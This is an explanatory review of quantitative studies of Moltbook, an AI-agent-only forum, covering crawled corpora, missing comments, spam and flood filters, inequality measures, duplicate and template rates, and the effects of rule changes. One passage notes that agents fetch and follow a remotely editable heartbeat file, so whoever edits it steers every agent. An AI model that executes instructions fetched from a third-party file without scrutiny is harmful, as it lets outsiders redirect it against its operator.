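# What AI agent forums contain: quantitative content analyses of Moltbook and other AI-only social networks

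## Moltbook and how its text is collected and counted

Moltbook is an internet forum whose participants are AI agents, programs that use a language model to read and write on the site. A human owner, called the operator, sets up each agent. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched the forum on January 28, 2026, and Meta bought it on March 10. Humans can read everything on it, but only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. Within days of the launch, researchers began copying its text in bulk. They have since measured how much of it repeats, what it is about, how hostile it is and whether the agents answer one another. Their figures often disagree. Some of the disagreement reflects real changes on the forum, but much of it comes from which weeks a team collected, what its software failed to fetch, and what the team excluded before counting.

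Moltbook works much like Reddit, the human discussion forum. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) describes its structure. An agent writes a post in a topic community, called a submolt, such as m/gaming. Other agents vote the post up or down and comment on it or on other comments, so the comments under a post form a tree. A direct reply to the post has depth 1, a reply to that reply has depth 2, and so on. The votes produce a score, which can determine the post's place in the feed. Approval from other agents also contributes to an agent's karma, the reputation number on its profile. Agents can subscribe to submolts and follow each other. Every new agent joins five submolts by default (m/announcements, m/general, m/introductions, m/blesstheirhearts and m/todayilearned), so those five are far more visible than the thousands of others.

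### How an agent takes part

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant program by Peter Steinberger. It runs on the operator's hardware, where it can manage files and connect to messaging apps (Fortune, 2026). *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) divides it into three components. A gateway manages the connections and runs the tools. Skills are text files that each describe a capability. A scheduler wakes the agent, every 30 minutes by default, to work through a list of recurring tasks.

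Agents join Moltbook through a skill. Willison (2026) described the procedure in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, two days after the launch. The operator sends the agent a link to skill.md, a file on Moltbook's server. The agent reads the file and runs the commands in it, which copy four files into a folder on the operator's machine. Further commands let the agent register an account, read posts, write posts and comments, and create submolts. The agent signs up and sends back a claim link, and the operator publishes a tweet to prove ownership. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, registration needs only a single call to Moltbook's programming interface (API), with no login, and the human check comes afterwards, so creating an account takes little effort.

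The skill file also contains instructions for returning to the site. In the January version, the agent adds an entry to its own task list to check whether at least four hours have passed since its last visit. If so, it fetches a second file, heartbeat.md, from moltbook.com, follows the instructions in it, and records the time. Moltbook later shortened the interval to 30 minutes, one of several changes to its instruction files. An agent can visit up to six times a day on the old schedule and up to 48 times on the new one.

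An agent's actions on each visit depend on the heartbeat, a file it downloads afresh from Moltbook's server each time. Until a redesign around March 1, the file was an eight-step checklist that had the agent read the feed and optionally comment or post. The redesigned list has four steps and puts replies to activity on the agent's own posts first. Anyone who edits the file changes the routine of every agent that follows it, which Willison immediately recognized as a security risk. This also affects how counts should be interpreted. When thousands of agents start commenting more in the same week, a new line in the checklist is a more likely cause than anything the agents picked up from each other.

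An agent running on its heartbeat posts at regular intervals, and human prompting disrupts this pattern. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, uses post timestamps to examine who controls an account. The API accepts any program with a valid key, so humans and plain scripts can post too, and a crawler copies their text along with the agents'.

### The main corpora

Researchers read the forum through the same API. A crawler, a program that copies data in bulk, downloads the newest posts and then the comments under each one. Researchers compute a study's figures from a corpus, which is the collection as it stood on a particular date.

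*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) uses one of the first snapshots, taken on January 31 with a read-only account. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a public dataset that a continuously running collector keeps adding to. Because the archive keeps growing, studies that use it can analyse different text. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) covers nine days of it, January 28 to February 5, while *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 days but limits its main analysis to 42 submolts with 377,018 posts. *Autoreflection* (2026) uses another public collection, compiled by Xirui Li, which stops on February 8. The two collections covering the longest periods are those of *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026), which runs to the end of July, and De Marzo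 and colleagues, which runs to October 6.

| Corpus | Dates in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Agents who wrote | Comments per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | Jan 27 – Jan 31 (3.5 days) | 13,875 | 115,031 | 6,159 | 8.3 |
| Xirui Li's dataset, used in *Autoreflection* | Jan 27 – Feb 8 | 290,251 | 1,836,711 | about 39,700 | 6.3 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Jan 27 – Mar 9 (40 days) | 1,312,238 | 6,706,016 | 120,852 | 5.1 |
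| Observatory Archive, 78-day version of Gautam and colleagues | Jan 27 – Apr 14 | 2,615,098 | 1,213,007 | 175,886 | 0.5 |
| Observatory Archive, 100-day version used by Li and colleagues | Jan 27 – May 6 | 3,105,136 | 1,691,560 | 179,062 | 0.5 |
| Di Ciocco and colleagues | Jan 28 – Jul 31 | 3,251,763 | 17,746,686 | 183,565 | 5.5 |
| De Marzo and colleagues | Jan 27 – Oct 6 | 4,189,979 | 19,617,496 | 184,909 | 4.7 |

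The two Observatory rows have about half a comment per post, compared with between 4.7 and 8.3 in every other corpus. The agents and the forum are the same, but the Observatory's collector missed most of the comments.

### What the crawlers miss

Gautam and colleagues' collector fetches the 50 newest posts every two minutes, so it can capture at most 36,000 posts a day. The median day in March and April had 20,421 posts, within that limit. On February 9, agents wrote 371,085 posts, and the team estimates that the collector captured fewer than 10 percent of them. The archive is less complete for comments, which the collector began fetching only on February 2. By the API's comment counts, 728,759 archived posts received comments, but the archive contains at least one comment for only 173,157 of them (23.8 percent). These gaps affect *Agents in the Wild*, which builds a network of replies from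 the archive's first nine days. The posts span all nine days, but the comments come mostly from the last four.

Even a crawler that requests the comments under a post may not get them all. The API returned at most 1,000 comments per request in the first days and returns at most 100 now. Holtz worked under the first limit, which affected only a small number of very busy posts. De Marzo and colleagues combine the results of repeated requests, and assembled a thread of 113,707 comments this way. They still vouch for completeness only for posts with fewer than 100 comments, where one request is enough. Just 20,564 posts, or 0.49 percent, have 100 comments or more, but they hold roughly 62 percent of all comments. The team excludes these posts when it measures the shape and timing of discussions, so its results on conversation structure cover nearly every post but only roughly 38 percent of comments.

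Zerhoudi and colleagues had a related problem. They found no way to page through deep threads, so their first pass collected only some of the nested replies. They then collected a fuller copy of 7,243 heavily commented posts, but gaps remained. For one post, the counter shows 99,463 comments, but the crawl contains 25,786.

When a crawler misses nested replies, threads look flatter than they were, post authors seem to return to their own threads less often, and exchanges look more one-sided. These patterns are among the best-known findings about Moltbook, and incomplete data of this kind will exaggerate them. The findings may still be right, since the more complete reply trees collected by De Marzo and colleagues are also shallow.

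Crawls also miss posts, and comparing two corpora gives some idea how many. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) uses a crawl that ends on March 16 and contains 2,126,738 posts, 814,500 more than Zerhoudi and colleagues have up to March 9. The extra week would add only about 123,000 posts at the rate of 17,616 a day that Zerhoudi and colleagues counted in early March. The rest of the gap more likely comes from the February surge. The highest daily volume that Zerhoudi and colleagues mention is 148,897 posts, around February 11, which is well under half the Observatory's figure for February 9. Their crawler, like the Observatory's, probably could not keep up.

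Over longer periods, changes in coverage can distort trends. De Marzo and colleagues captured essentially every post in the launch weeks but only about 85 percent of new posts from June onward, and they captured only some of the comments on the oldest posts. Even if the posting rate had stayed constant all year, their raw post counts would have dropped by about 15 percent in the summer.

### Registered accounts and active ones

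On January 30, the home page that Willison captured showed 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts. Even if every post came from a different agent, fewer than one in ten agents had posted. By June 6, the site's counter showed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which it listed 206,839 as human-verified. De Marzo and colleagues find that 184,909 agents ever posted or commented, only about 12 percent of an earlier count of 1.5 million registered accounts. The same agents would be about 6 percent of the June total. Since one operator can register many accounts, neither total is a count of people.

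The number of active accounts looks like one of the more reliable figures about Moltbook. Di Ciocco and colleagues found 183,565 by the end of July, and De Marzo and colleagues, using a different crawler, found 184,909 by October 6. The difference works out to about 20 new accounts a day, which fits De Marzo and colleagues' observation that only a few tens of new agents were becoming active each day by then.

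Of the 183,565 active accounts, 179,651 wrote at least one post, but only 45,507 wrote a comment. Three-quarters of active accounts therefore never replied to anyone. The 17.7 million comments average about 390 per account that commented, or 97 per active account, and either figure could be reported as the average per agent.

Counts of communities, called submolts, have the same problem. Holtz counted 4,532 submolts in the first days, but only 486 contained a post. De Marzo and colleagues report 33,324, many of which were probably empty too, since Di Ciocco and colleagues found posts in only 7,240.

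### Floods and filters

Even a complete set of comments can mislead, because automated accounts flooded some of the threads. De Marzo and colleagues noticed posts with oddly regular comment totals: 505, 1,005, 1,505, 2,005. When they read these threads they found repetitive, low-quality comments from a handful of accounts. They then wrote a filter that examines every post with at least five stored comments and applies two tests:

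- fewer than 50 percent of the comments have unique text;
- the number of different authors is less than 20 percent of the number of comments.

The filter caught 33,578 posts, or 0.8 percent of the total. These flooded threads contain roughly 10 million comments, about half of all those stored, and the team excludes them from all its later analyses. Excluding them can greatly change any average over comments, such as their length, repetition or hostility, but will hardly change averages over posts.

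The filter may also remove real conversations. If two agents write eleven different comments between them, the ratio of authors to comments is 18 percent, so the thread fails the second test. The published description does not make clear whether failing one test is enough for removal. If it is, the filter removes long dialogues between two agents, which researchers studying social behaviour would want to keep. Most of the deleted text must still be flood, since the deleted posts average about 300 comments each, but researchers studying dialogue ought to check whether real exchanges were removed with it.

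Other teams clean their data differently. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a spam flag, applied to individual items, on 10.0 percent of posts and 1.1 percent of comments. De Marzo and colleagues count an item as spam if it belongs to a flooded thread, which covers under 1 percent of posts and half of the comments.

*Do AI Agents Gossip?* excludes whole submolts from its corpus. It drops five that carry mostly minting posts, which are machine-readable messages whose only purpose is to create units of a crypto token, and every submolt with fewer than 0.05 comments per post. This removes 449,161 posts, or 21 percent of the corpus. If a phrase occurred in 100,000 of the remaining posts and none of the dropped ones, filtering alone would raise its share from 4.7 to 6.0 percent of posts. Because the second rule selects submolts by their comments per post, the filtered corpus is also poorly suited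 to measuring how often posts attract comments.

### The measuring tools

Most of the studies rely on a few standard methods for turning text and activity into numbers.

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, cos(x, y) = x·y / (|x| |y|), which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if each list had only two numbers, a post about crypto wallets might be (3, 4), one about token prices (4, 3) and a poem (4, −3). The wallet post would then have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96 to the price post and 0 to the poem. Li and colleagues and Di Ciocco and colleagues both use an embedding model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which gives each text 384 numbers. Li and colleagues embed the title and body of each post, while Di Ciocco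 and colleagues embed only the title, so similarities from the two studies are not directly comparable.

A topic model groups texts without labels given in advance. For example, if three posts share words like "token", "wallet" and "mint" and three others share "memory", "session" and "context", the model sorts the six posts into two groups and lists the typical words of each. The analyst then names the groups "crypto" and "memory". With many methods, the analyst also chooses the number of groups or a setting that largely determines it, so the number of topics in a study depends on the settings as well as the forum.

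A classifier applies labels fixed in advance. The simplest kind looks for keywords. Holtz counts a message under the theme of identity if it contains at least one word from a list that includes "consciousness" and "soul" but also "think" and "feel". "I think the server is down" therefore counts as both identity talk and technical talk, because "server" is on another list. Zerhoudi and colleagues use a more elaborate classifier. They cluster the embeddings of 44,376 posts that two human experts labelled, then give every further text the label of the nearest cluster.

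How much a classifier's mistakes matter depends on the base rate, the share of items in the corpus that have the property being measured. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts are hostile, and a classifier catches all 1,000 but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags about 11,000 posts, and roughly ten out of eleven are false alarms.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everybody has the same amount to nearly 1 when one member of a large group has everything. For n agents with x₁, x₂, … posts each and T posts altogether, it is

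G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2nT).

Suppose nine agents post once each and a tenth posts 91 times, so n is 10 and T is 100. The tenth agent differs from each of the other nine by 90 posts, and the sum counts each pair twice, so it equals 2 × 9 × 90 = 1,620. Dividing by 2 × 10 × 100 = 2,000 gives 0.81.

Adding 90 registered accounts that never post would raise the coefficient to 0.98, even though no account had written more or less. Holtz reports a Gini coefficient of 0.839 for activity among the 6,159 accounts that wrote something. Including the silent accounts would raise that figure too.

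Di Ciocco and colleagues correct for a similar problem when they measure how evenly an agent spreads its comments over submolts. An agent with ten comments can reach at most ten of the 7,240 submolts, so its Gini coefficient (g) cannot fall below 0.9986. They subtract this minimum (g*) and rescale the result, (g − g*) / (1 − g*), so that 0 means the agent spread its comments as evenly as it could.

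### Why a share needs its denominator

A percentage of Moltbook's text can be interpreted only if one knows what it is a percentage of. For example, the share of posts with at least one comment varies widely between datasets. Holtz reports 94.6 percent for the first three and a half days, while Zerhoudi and colleagues report 40.4 percent over 40 days. In the eight-month corpus of De Marzo and colleagues, with the flooded threads excluded, 1,832,362 of 4,156,400 posts have a comment, or 44 percent. In the 78-day Observatory Archive, the share is 28 percent according to the posts' comment counters, but under 7 percent when based on the comments actually in the archive. Much of the fall from 94.6 percent reflects a change in the forum itself, which took on an enormous volume of posts after its first days. The difference between the archive's two figures comes entirely from the collector, since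 both cover the same posts and dates.

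## How activity and content changed after launch

Moltbook grew for about two weeks. By early March, most of the agents that joined then had stopped writing, and activity kept falling into the autumn.

### The launch and the two February peaks

Holtz counts one post on January 27, 44 on January 28 and about 400 on January 29. On January 30, when the forum became widely known, agents wrote about 7,400 posts and 57,600 comments. They created 4,464 submolts that day, 98 percent of those in Holtz's snapshot. For January 31, *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts 38,732 posts, and Li counts nearly 43,000.

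A security breach then took the forum offline for about 44 hours. According to Li, it came back on February 3 with every login token reset, so agents could not post again until their operators reconnected them. Li had classed agents that posted at regular intervals as autonomous, and 75.4 percent of these did not appear again in the two-week corpus. The exact hours of the outage are unclear, because Li gives both January 31 and February 1 as its start, and *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 7,899 posts on February 2, when the site should have been down.

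Comments peaked between February 4 and 6. Zerhoudi and colleagues count 2.2 million on a single day, a third of all comments in their 40-day dataset. Automated flooding probably accounts for much of the peak. In Li's corpus, four accounts that acted within fractions of a second of one another wrote 32 percent of all comments.

The peak in posts came about a week later. Zerhoudi and colleagues count up to 148,897 posts a day on February 11 and 12, but fewer than 10,000 comments. Chen and colleagues find no such peak, and count 3,600 to 4,400 posts a day from February 10 to 16. They collected the forum's posts on February 9 and again on February 16, and found that Moltbook had deleted 57,093 posts in between. About 87 percent of these matched their spam keywords, and most came from token minting. Moltbook may also have deleted the bulk posts of February 11 and 12. Chen and colleagues could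 not have noticed, because posts written after the first collection and deleted before the second appear in neither. Their figure of zero deletions among posts from that week therefore doesn't show whether Moltbook deleted any.

Posts also drew fewer comments as February went on. In Chen and colleagues' data, after they removed spam, the mean number of comments per post fell from 31.7 (January 27 to February 6) to 8.3 (February 7 to 9) and then to 1.7 (February 10 to 16). A few very long threads inflate the first mean. Two posts with 112,796 and 76,384 comments add about one comment to the average over 184,262 posts. The median was 4 in the first two periods and 0 in the third, so the drop for a typical post came around February 10.

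### The decline to October

Researchers writing in February saw activity surge and then level off. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a "relatively stabilized state" with tens of thousands of posts a day. Eight months of data from De Marzo and colleagues show that activity later declined. The number of agents posting or commenting each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch, two-thirds of all the agents that had written anything by October, and then fell by more than a factor of ten. By early October, agents were writing roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, and only a few tens of agents a day were becoming active for the first time. Fewer than 12,400 agents a week were therefore writing about 70,000 posts, an average of more than five each. The crawler missed some posts from June onward, but far too few to explain the drop.

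Di Ciocco and colleagues find the same burst in the second week. In their data, posts keep falling through July, while comments fluctuate around a steady level. They compare this with Reddit, where posts and comments both rose from January 23 to July 26, 2008, the six months after it first let users create their own communities.

### How long agents stay

Zerhoudi and colleagues count an agent as stopped if its last post or comment came more than two days before their crawl ended on March 9. Of the 53,809 agents with at least five actions, 49,891 (92.7 percent) had stopped. A summary in the same paper gives 96.5 percent without explaining the difference. An agent that paused for three days and returned after the crawl would count as stopped, but an agent on a 30-minute heartbeat should rarely pause that long.

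Among agents that stopped writing, the largest group wrote for the last time around February 1 and 2. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to a surge of new agents that did not stay. The outage is another likely cause, because it cut off every agent whose operator did not reconnect it.

Price and colleagues report much shorter lifetimes. They measure the time between an account's first and last action during the first twelve days and find a median of 2.48 minutes. Only 40.8 percent of accounts lasted an hour, 23.6 percent a day and 13.1 percent three days. These figures are almost certainly too low. Their crawl contains 20,040 posts up to February 8, whereas Xirui Li's dataset contains 290,251 for nearly the same dates. Their crawl has about 7 percent as many posts but 38 percent as many agents, so it probably captured only one or two posts from many agents that wrote more. The 46.3 percent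 of accounts with a single recorded action have a lifetime of zero. Agents that joined late also had little time left before the crawl ended, which explains at least part of the fall in mean lifetime from 85 hours for the earliest arrivals to 0.7 hours for the latest.

Six months of data give a better view of how long users stayed active. Di Ciocco and colleagues define a lifetime as the number of days between a user's first and last post, with a minimum of one, and group users by lifetime into five-day bins. On Moltbook, the number of users per bin drops from tens of thousands at lifetimes under two weeks to hundreds at three months or more. On early Reddit, it stays roughly level. The end of data collection cuts some measured lifetimes short on both sites, but this mostly affects Reddit, whose users kept arriving throughout the six months. Most of Moltbook's agents had arrived by early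 March and could have reached lifetimes of nearly five months.

Di Ciocco and colleagues also divide each user's posts and comments by the user's lifetime. The median rate is 2.5 a day on Moltbook and 1 on Reddit. They call a user active if the user's rate exceeds the site's median, and many short-lived Moltbook agents fall below it. The team takes this as evidence that agents tried the forum briefly and never returned. But part of the contrast with Reddit comes from the different thresholds. A user who posts once on a single day has a rate of 1, which matches Reddit's median but falls short of Moltbook's. The contrast is more telling at long lifetimes, where the number of active Reddit users rises again beyond 150 days and Moltbook has no comparable group of committed agents.

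### How fast attention to a post fades

A post that gets any comments usually gets the first one almost at once. The median wait was 24 seconds in Holtz's data and 55 seconds over the 40 days of Zerhoudi and colleagues. De Marzo and colleagues measure what happens afterwards. If N(t) is the number of comments a post has at age t, they compute

γ(t) = ⟨N(t) / N(t − Δt)⟩ − 1,

where Δt is 30 minutes and the angle brackets stand for an average over all posts that already had a comment at the start of the interval. A thread that grows from 10 comments to 11 in half an hour contributes 0.1. The growth rate γ falls roughly as 1/t, as earlier researchers had found on Twitter. Under an exact 1/t rule, a ten-hour-old thread grows at a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old thread. The fitted exponent is −1.23, which makes it about a seventeenth.

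This pattern held from February to August, although far fewer agents were active by the end. The team took the posts made on the 15th of each month and followed each for 30 days. Comments tapered off at nearly the same rate in all seven groups, which exclude the giant threads. Most posts received their last comment within hours, and a few kept receiving comments for days.

### Six changes to the instruction files

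Moltbook repeatedly rewrote the files that tell agents what to do, and Zerhoudi and colleagues use these edits to look for causes. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, holds 41 copies of the files from January 30 to March 5: 27 of skill.md, 12 of heartbeat.md and 2 of rules.md, which sets limits on posting. The team compared consecutive copies and found six changes. They treat each change as a natural experiment, an event that can be studied like an experiment even though researchers did not arrange it, and compare the seven days before it with the seven days after. They have only four days of data after the last change.

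| Date in 2026 | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 31 | At most 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | – | No visible effect |
| Feb 5 | A visit every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | Median wait for first comment 36.2 s; 90.1% of posts have a comment | 51.2 s; 32.0% |
| Feb 8 | Caps for an agent's first 24 hours: 3 posts, 20 comments, 1 new community | 32.91 actions on an agent's first day | 3.96 |
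| Feb 14 | Ban on crypto promotion in m/general | 24,055 crypto posts a day, 40.5% of the submolt | 4,167 a day, 35.7% |
| Feb 25 | Maths puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser rules on following | 12,176 posts a day; 8.3% flagged as spam | 31,629 a day; 15.6% |
| About Mar 1 | New heartbeat with four steps | 33,868 posts a day | 17,616 a day |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints such as caps change behaviour immediately, while general advice has no effect until it becomes a step in the checklist.

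### How far the instructions explain the changes

None of the six comparisons has a control group of agents or communities that the change did not affect. The forum's volume changed several-fold from week to week, so a difference between two weeks may be unrelated to the new rule. The windows also overlap. The week before February 5 includes the launch and the outage, and the week after it includes the new-agent caps and the start of the flood of minting posts.

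For example, crypto posts in m/general, mostly minting posts, fell by 83 percent after the crypto rule, but their share of the submolt's posts fell by only 4.8 percentage points. These figures imply that total posts in m/general fell from about 59,400 to 11,700 a day, and that non-crypto posts, which the rule did not forbid, fell by 79 percent. Had crypto posts also fallen by 79 percent, agents would have written about 5,100 a day instead of 4,167. The rule may therefore have reduced crypto posts by a little under a fifth. Most of the drop reflects the end of the surge of February 11 and 12, which was in the "before" week.

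The caps on new agents probably don't explain most of the 88 percent fall in first-day activity, even though they targeted exactly that activity. First-day posts hardly changed, going from 3.78 per new agent to 3.57, which is above the supposed limit of three. Nearly all of the drop was in comments, which fell from about 29 per new agent to 0.4, although the rule allowed 20. A cap of 20 could push the average that low only if a few very busy newcomers had previously written almost all the comments. More likely, the newcomers were different. Their number rose from 24,478 to 68,629 in the week when bulk posting peaked, and an account that exists to mint tokens has little reason to comment. Agents older than a day would have made a good control group, because the caps did not apply to them.

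After February 25, the number of posts rose by 160 percent and the share with a spam flag nearly doubled. The puzzles and the looser rules on following arrived in the same update, so their effects cannot be separated in these data. Most of the extra posts had not passed the puzzle when the crawler recorded them. Verified posts rose only 19 percent, from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, and their share of all posts fell from 60.3 to 27.6 percent. Many posts were already verified in the week before the update, which suggests that some form of verification was running before it appeared in the archived file.

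This surge serves as the "before" period for the heartbeat redesign. Posts fell by 48 percent to 17,616 a day, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to a new instruction to agents not to post merely because time has passed. But that is more than the 12,176 a day in the week before February 25, so the surge may simply have ended. The team also dates the redesign to about March 1 but splits the data at March 5, when the Wayback Machine captured the new file, so the "before" period may include several days under the new instructions.

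The redesign is also the best test of whether a checklist step works where general advice had failed, but the results are weak. The new checklist put replying to comments on an agent's own posts first, yet the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1 to 12.7 percent. The new file also tells agents to upvote what they enjoy. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 percent, but the share of posts with one fell from 62.5 to 60.9 percent. Four days may be too short to see an effect. The best reason to think that the files steer the agents is still that the software fetches and follows them, and these comparisons add little further evidence.

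### Which launch patterns lasted

De Marzo and colleagues also checked whether statistical patterns from the launch weeks held over the full eight months. Posts and subscribers remained very unevenly spread across submolts. Upvotes still increased more slowly than comments, so a post with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit the two increase in proportion.

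The distribution of comments per post changed after launch. At launch it followed a power law with an exponent of about 2, so posts with more than 1,000 comments were about a tenth as common as posts with more than 100. Over the whole period, a lognormal curve fits better because the largest threads are rarer than a power law predicts. The distribution of thread depth also changed, from one peak to two.

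### Changes in subject matter

Price and colleagues track three themes by counting posts that contain words from fixed lists. Posts with religious language, including those about an invented religion called Crustafarianism, fell from 14.3 percent of all posts on January 29 to 3.5 percent on February 8. Crypto language rose from 3.6 percent to a peak of 16.3 percent on February 6. Hackathon language went from nothing to 9.4 percent on February 4, when agents began submitting competition entries to m/usdc. The forum had only about 400 posts on January 29, so roughly 60 of them were religious, and the number of religious posts probably rose even as their share fell.

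With spam removed, the mix of topics looks steadier. Across Chen and colleagues' three periods, posts about consciousness, identity and experience make up 9.9, 10.1 and 9.6 percent. Tutorials and reports of things agents had built rise from 14.8 to 18.3 percent, while posts about Moltbook itself fall from 14.2 to 9.0 percent. These labels also come from keywords, and more than 40 percent of posts match none of them. The crypto share of m/general varied much more. Zerhoudi and colleagues put it at 40.5 percent in the week before February 14, 15.1 percent in the week before February 25 and 53.1 percent in the week after.

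The evidence for later months is about Moltbook's communities, called submolts. Di Ciocco and colleagues compared embeddings of post titles with embeddings of submolt names through July. The titles became less similar to the names over time, and towards the end the submolts also became more like one another. Reddit's communities stayed comparatively stable on both measures over six months. The set of submolts active enough to measure also changed, so some of the falling similarity between titles and names may reflect which communities stayed active.

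## Duplicate, templated and near-identical posts

Many messages on Moltbook repeat others. *Agents in the Wild* finds that about a fifth of posts and half of comments up to February 5 were word-for-word copies. Other published rates vary from 3 to 34 percent, mainly because researchers counted different kinds of messages over different periods.

### What counts as a copy

An exact duplicate is a message whose full text matches another's. To find duplicates, a program computes a hash of each message, a short code that is always the same for identical texts and almost always different otherwise. Messages with the same code are counted as duplicates. An extra space can change the code. *CMASS* (2026), which looked for duplicates in a large collection of web pages, found two groups with the same visible text that counted as different because of a single whitespace character. Collapsing spaces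 before hashing avoids this.

A template is a text that agents reuse many times, sometimes with small changes. In one cluster of 193 posts, Price and colleagues found mostly verification messages for Fomolt, a trading platform for agents. These messages read "Verifying my identity for Fomolt" followed by a code. If each post has a different code, hashing finds no duplicates among them.

Near-duplicates share most of their wording. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that two texts have in common divided by the number they use between them:

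J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The blogger altsoph, in *Moltbook Anatomy*, describes an agent called RosaBot that posted almost the same text every few hours. Two of its posts open with "Every time my session ends, I die." Together they use 38 different words, 26 of which appear in both, so their similarity is 26/38, or 0.68. Some studies would count them as near-duplicates because their cut-off is 0.5, while others require 0.9 or more.

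Texts can also share a theme but little wording. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that paraphrases and translations can have low Jaccard similarity, though their embeddings may still lie close together. However, Price and colleagues' model did not recognise the lobster emoji, so it gave identical embeddings to 116 posts made up only of lobster emojis, regardless of how many each contained.

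A paper could report any of several figures as "the duplicate rate", even if it counts only exact duplicates. Suppose a forum has 100 messages, of which 70 are unique and the other 30 consist of ten texts posted three times each. Then 30 percent of messages have the same text as another message, 20 percent repeat an earlier message, and 12.5 percent of the 80 distinct texts appear more than once.

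These rates should exclude messages that a crawler fetched twice, which have the same ID as well as the same text. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 14,225 such comments in their 40-day crawl, about 0.2 percent of the total.

### Rates for posts and comments

Holtz hashed posts and comments together. The investor Tunguz (2026) counted only posts, as did *Behind the Prompt*, an earlier paper by Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026). *Agents in the Wild* gives separate figures for posts and comments.

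| Source | Dates in 2026 | Messages | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunguz | Jan 28 – Feb 2 | 7,191 posts | 3.0% |
| *Agents in the Wild* | Jan 28 – Feb 5 | 137,485 posts | 20.6% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues, *Behind the Prompt* | Jan 28 – Feb 8 | 370,737 posts | 32.9% |
| Holtz | Jan 27 – Jan 31 | 128,906 posts and comments | 34.1% |
| *Agents in the Wild* | Jan 28 – Feb 5 | 345,580 comments | 51.2% |

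Comments make up 89 percent of the messages Holtz analyzed, so the 34.1 percent duplicate rate mostly reflects comments. If only 3 percent of the posts were duplicates, as in Tunguz's sample, the rate among comments would be about 38 percent.

Some of the repeated comments may be coincidences, because short texts match more easily. In the web pages that *CMASS* examined, about 20 percent of texts under 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) had an exact duplicate. The median Moltbook comment has 22 tokens, according to *Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026).

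The duplicate rate among posts rises from 3 percent in data ending February 2 to 33 percent in data ending February 8. Minting posts explain part of the rise. In *Agents in the Wild*, the most common duplicated title is "CLAW Mint", with 2,043 posts. Sample size also matters. Tunguz collected 7,191 posts over six days, while Chen and colleagues count 188,592 over the forum's first eleven days, or about 17,000 a day. If a crawl collects one post in ten at random and a text appears on the forum exactly twice, a sample that includes one copy has only a one in ten chance of including the other. Tunguz's 3 percent is therefore probably much too low for the forum as a whole. *Behind the Prompt* covers 51.7 percent of the posts up to February 8, so its 32.9 percent may be somewhat low too. That paper also mentions removing exact duplicates but doesn't explain how a third of the posts could still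 match another. Perhaps only repeated downloads were removed.

The number of duplicates found also depends on the crawl date, because Moltbook later deleted 89 percent of the posts from February 9, most of them minting posts. A team that first crawled that day's posts a week later would have found far fewer duplicates.

### Holtz's seven templates

Holtz lists the seven texts that occur most often:

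| Text, shortened | Copies | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| "we are drowning in text. our gpus are burning…" | 2,623 | 2.0% |
| "the president has arrived! check m/trump-coin…" (longer version) | 2,050 | 1.6% |
| "this hits different. i've been thinking about…" | 1,557 | 1.2% |
| "yo fren ai wanna make a few buck?…" | 1,521 | 1.2% |
| "the president has arrived! check m/trump-coin" (shorter version) | 715 | 0.6% |
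| "interesting question. my default is…" | 625 | 0.5% |
| "openclaw repurposing challenge…" | 548 | 0.4% |

Holtz reports that these seven templates account for 16.1 percent of all messages, but the listed counts add up to only 9,639, or 7.5 percent. The smaller figure is safer to use, and it implies that most of the duplication comes from texts outside the top seven.

Holtz also compared random pairs of the remaining, unduplicated messages. Their mean Jaccard similarity was 0.041, and only 0.20 percent of pairs exceeded 0.5. Holtz concludes that agents copied templates verbatim and rarely adapted them. The high rate of exact duplicates shows that verbatim copying was common, but random pairs are a poor way to look for adapted copies. About 85,000 messages form 3.6 billion pairs, so a random sample will almost never pair a message with its only close match. A single group of 3,800 reworded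 copies, or 4.5 percent of those messages, would be enough to put 0.20 percent of pairs above 0.5, but would raise the mean by less than 0.002. The two versions of the "president" message show that some adaptation occurred. Jaccard similarity also misses paraphrase, so the low mean cannot rule it out.

A full search for near-duplicates is feasible with MinHash, the standard shortcut described in *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026). MinHash reduces each text to a short list of numbers, and the share of positions at which two lists agree approximates the Jaccard similarity of the texts. It can find many more duplicates than exact matching. On 13,197 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports 5.81 percent duplicates with exact matching and 31.32 percent with MinHash.

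### Boilerplate among clustered posts

Price and colleagues grouped the embeddings of 20,040 posts into 118 topic clusters, which took in 7,094 posts and left the rest unassigned. Three of the ten largest clusters consist of minting commands (643 posts), and another is the cluster of 193 identity checks. Together, these 836 posts make up 31 percent of the posts in the ten largest clusters, 12 percent of all clustered posts and 4 percent of the whole corpus. The team describes them as nearly a third of all clustered posts, but that share applies only to the ten largest clusters. Smaller clusters may contain more boilerplate, so 12 percent is a minimum.

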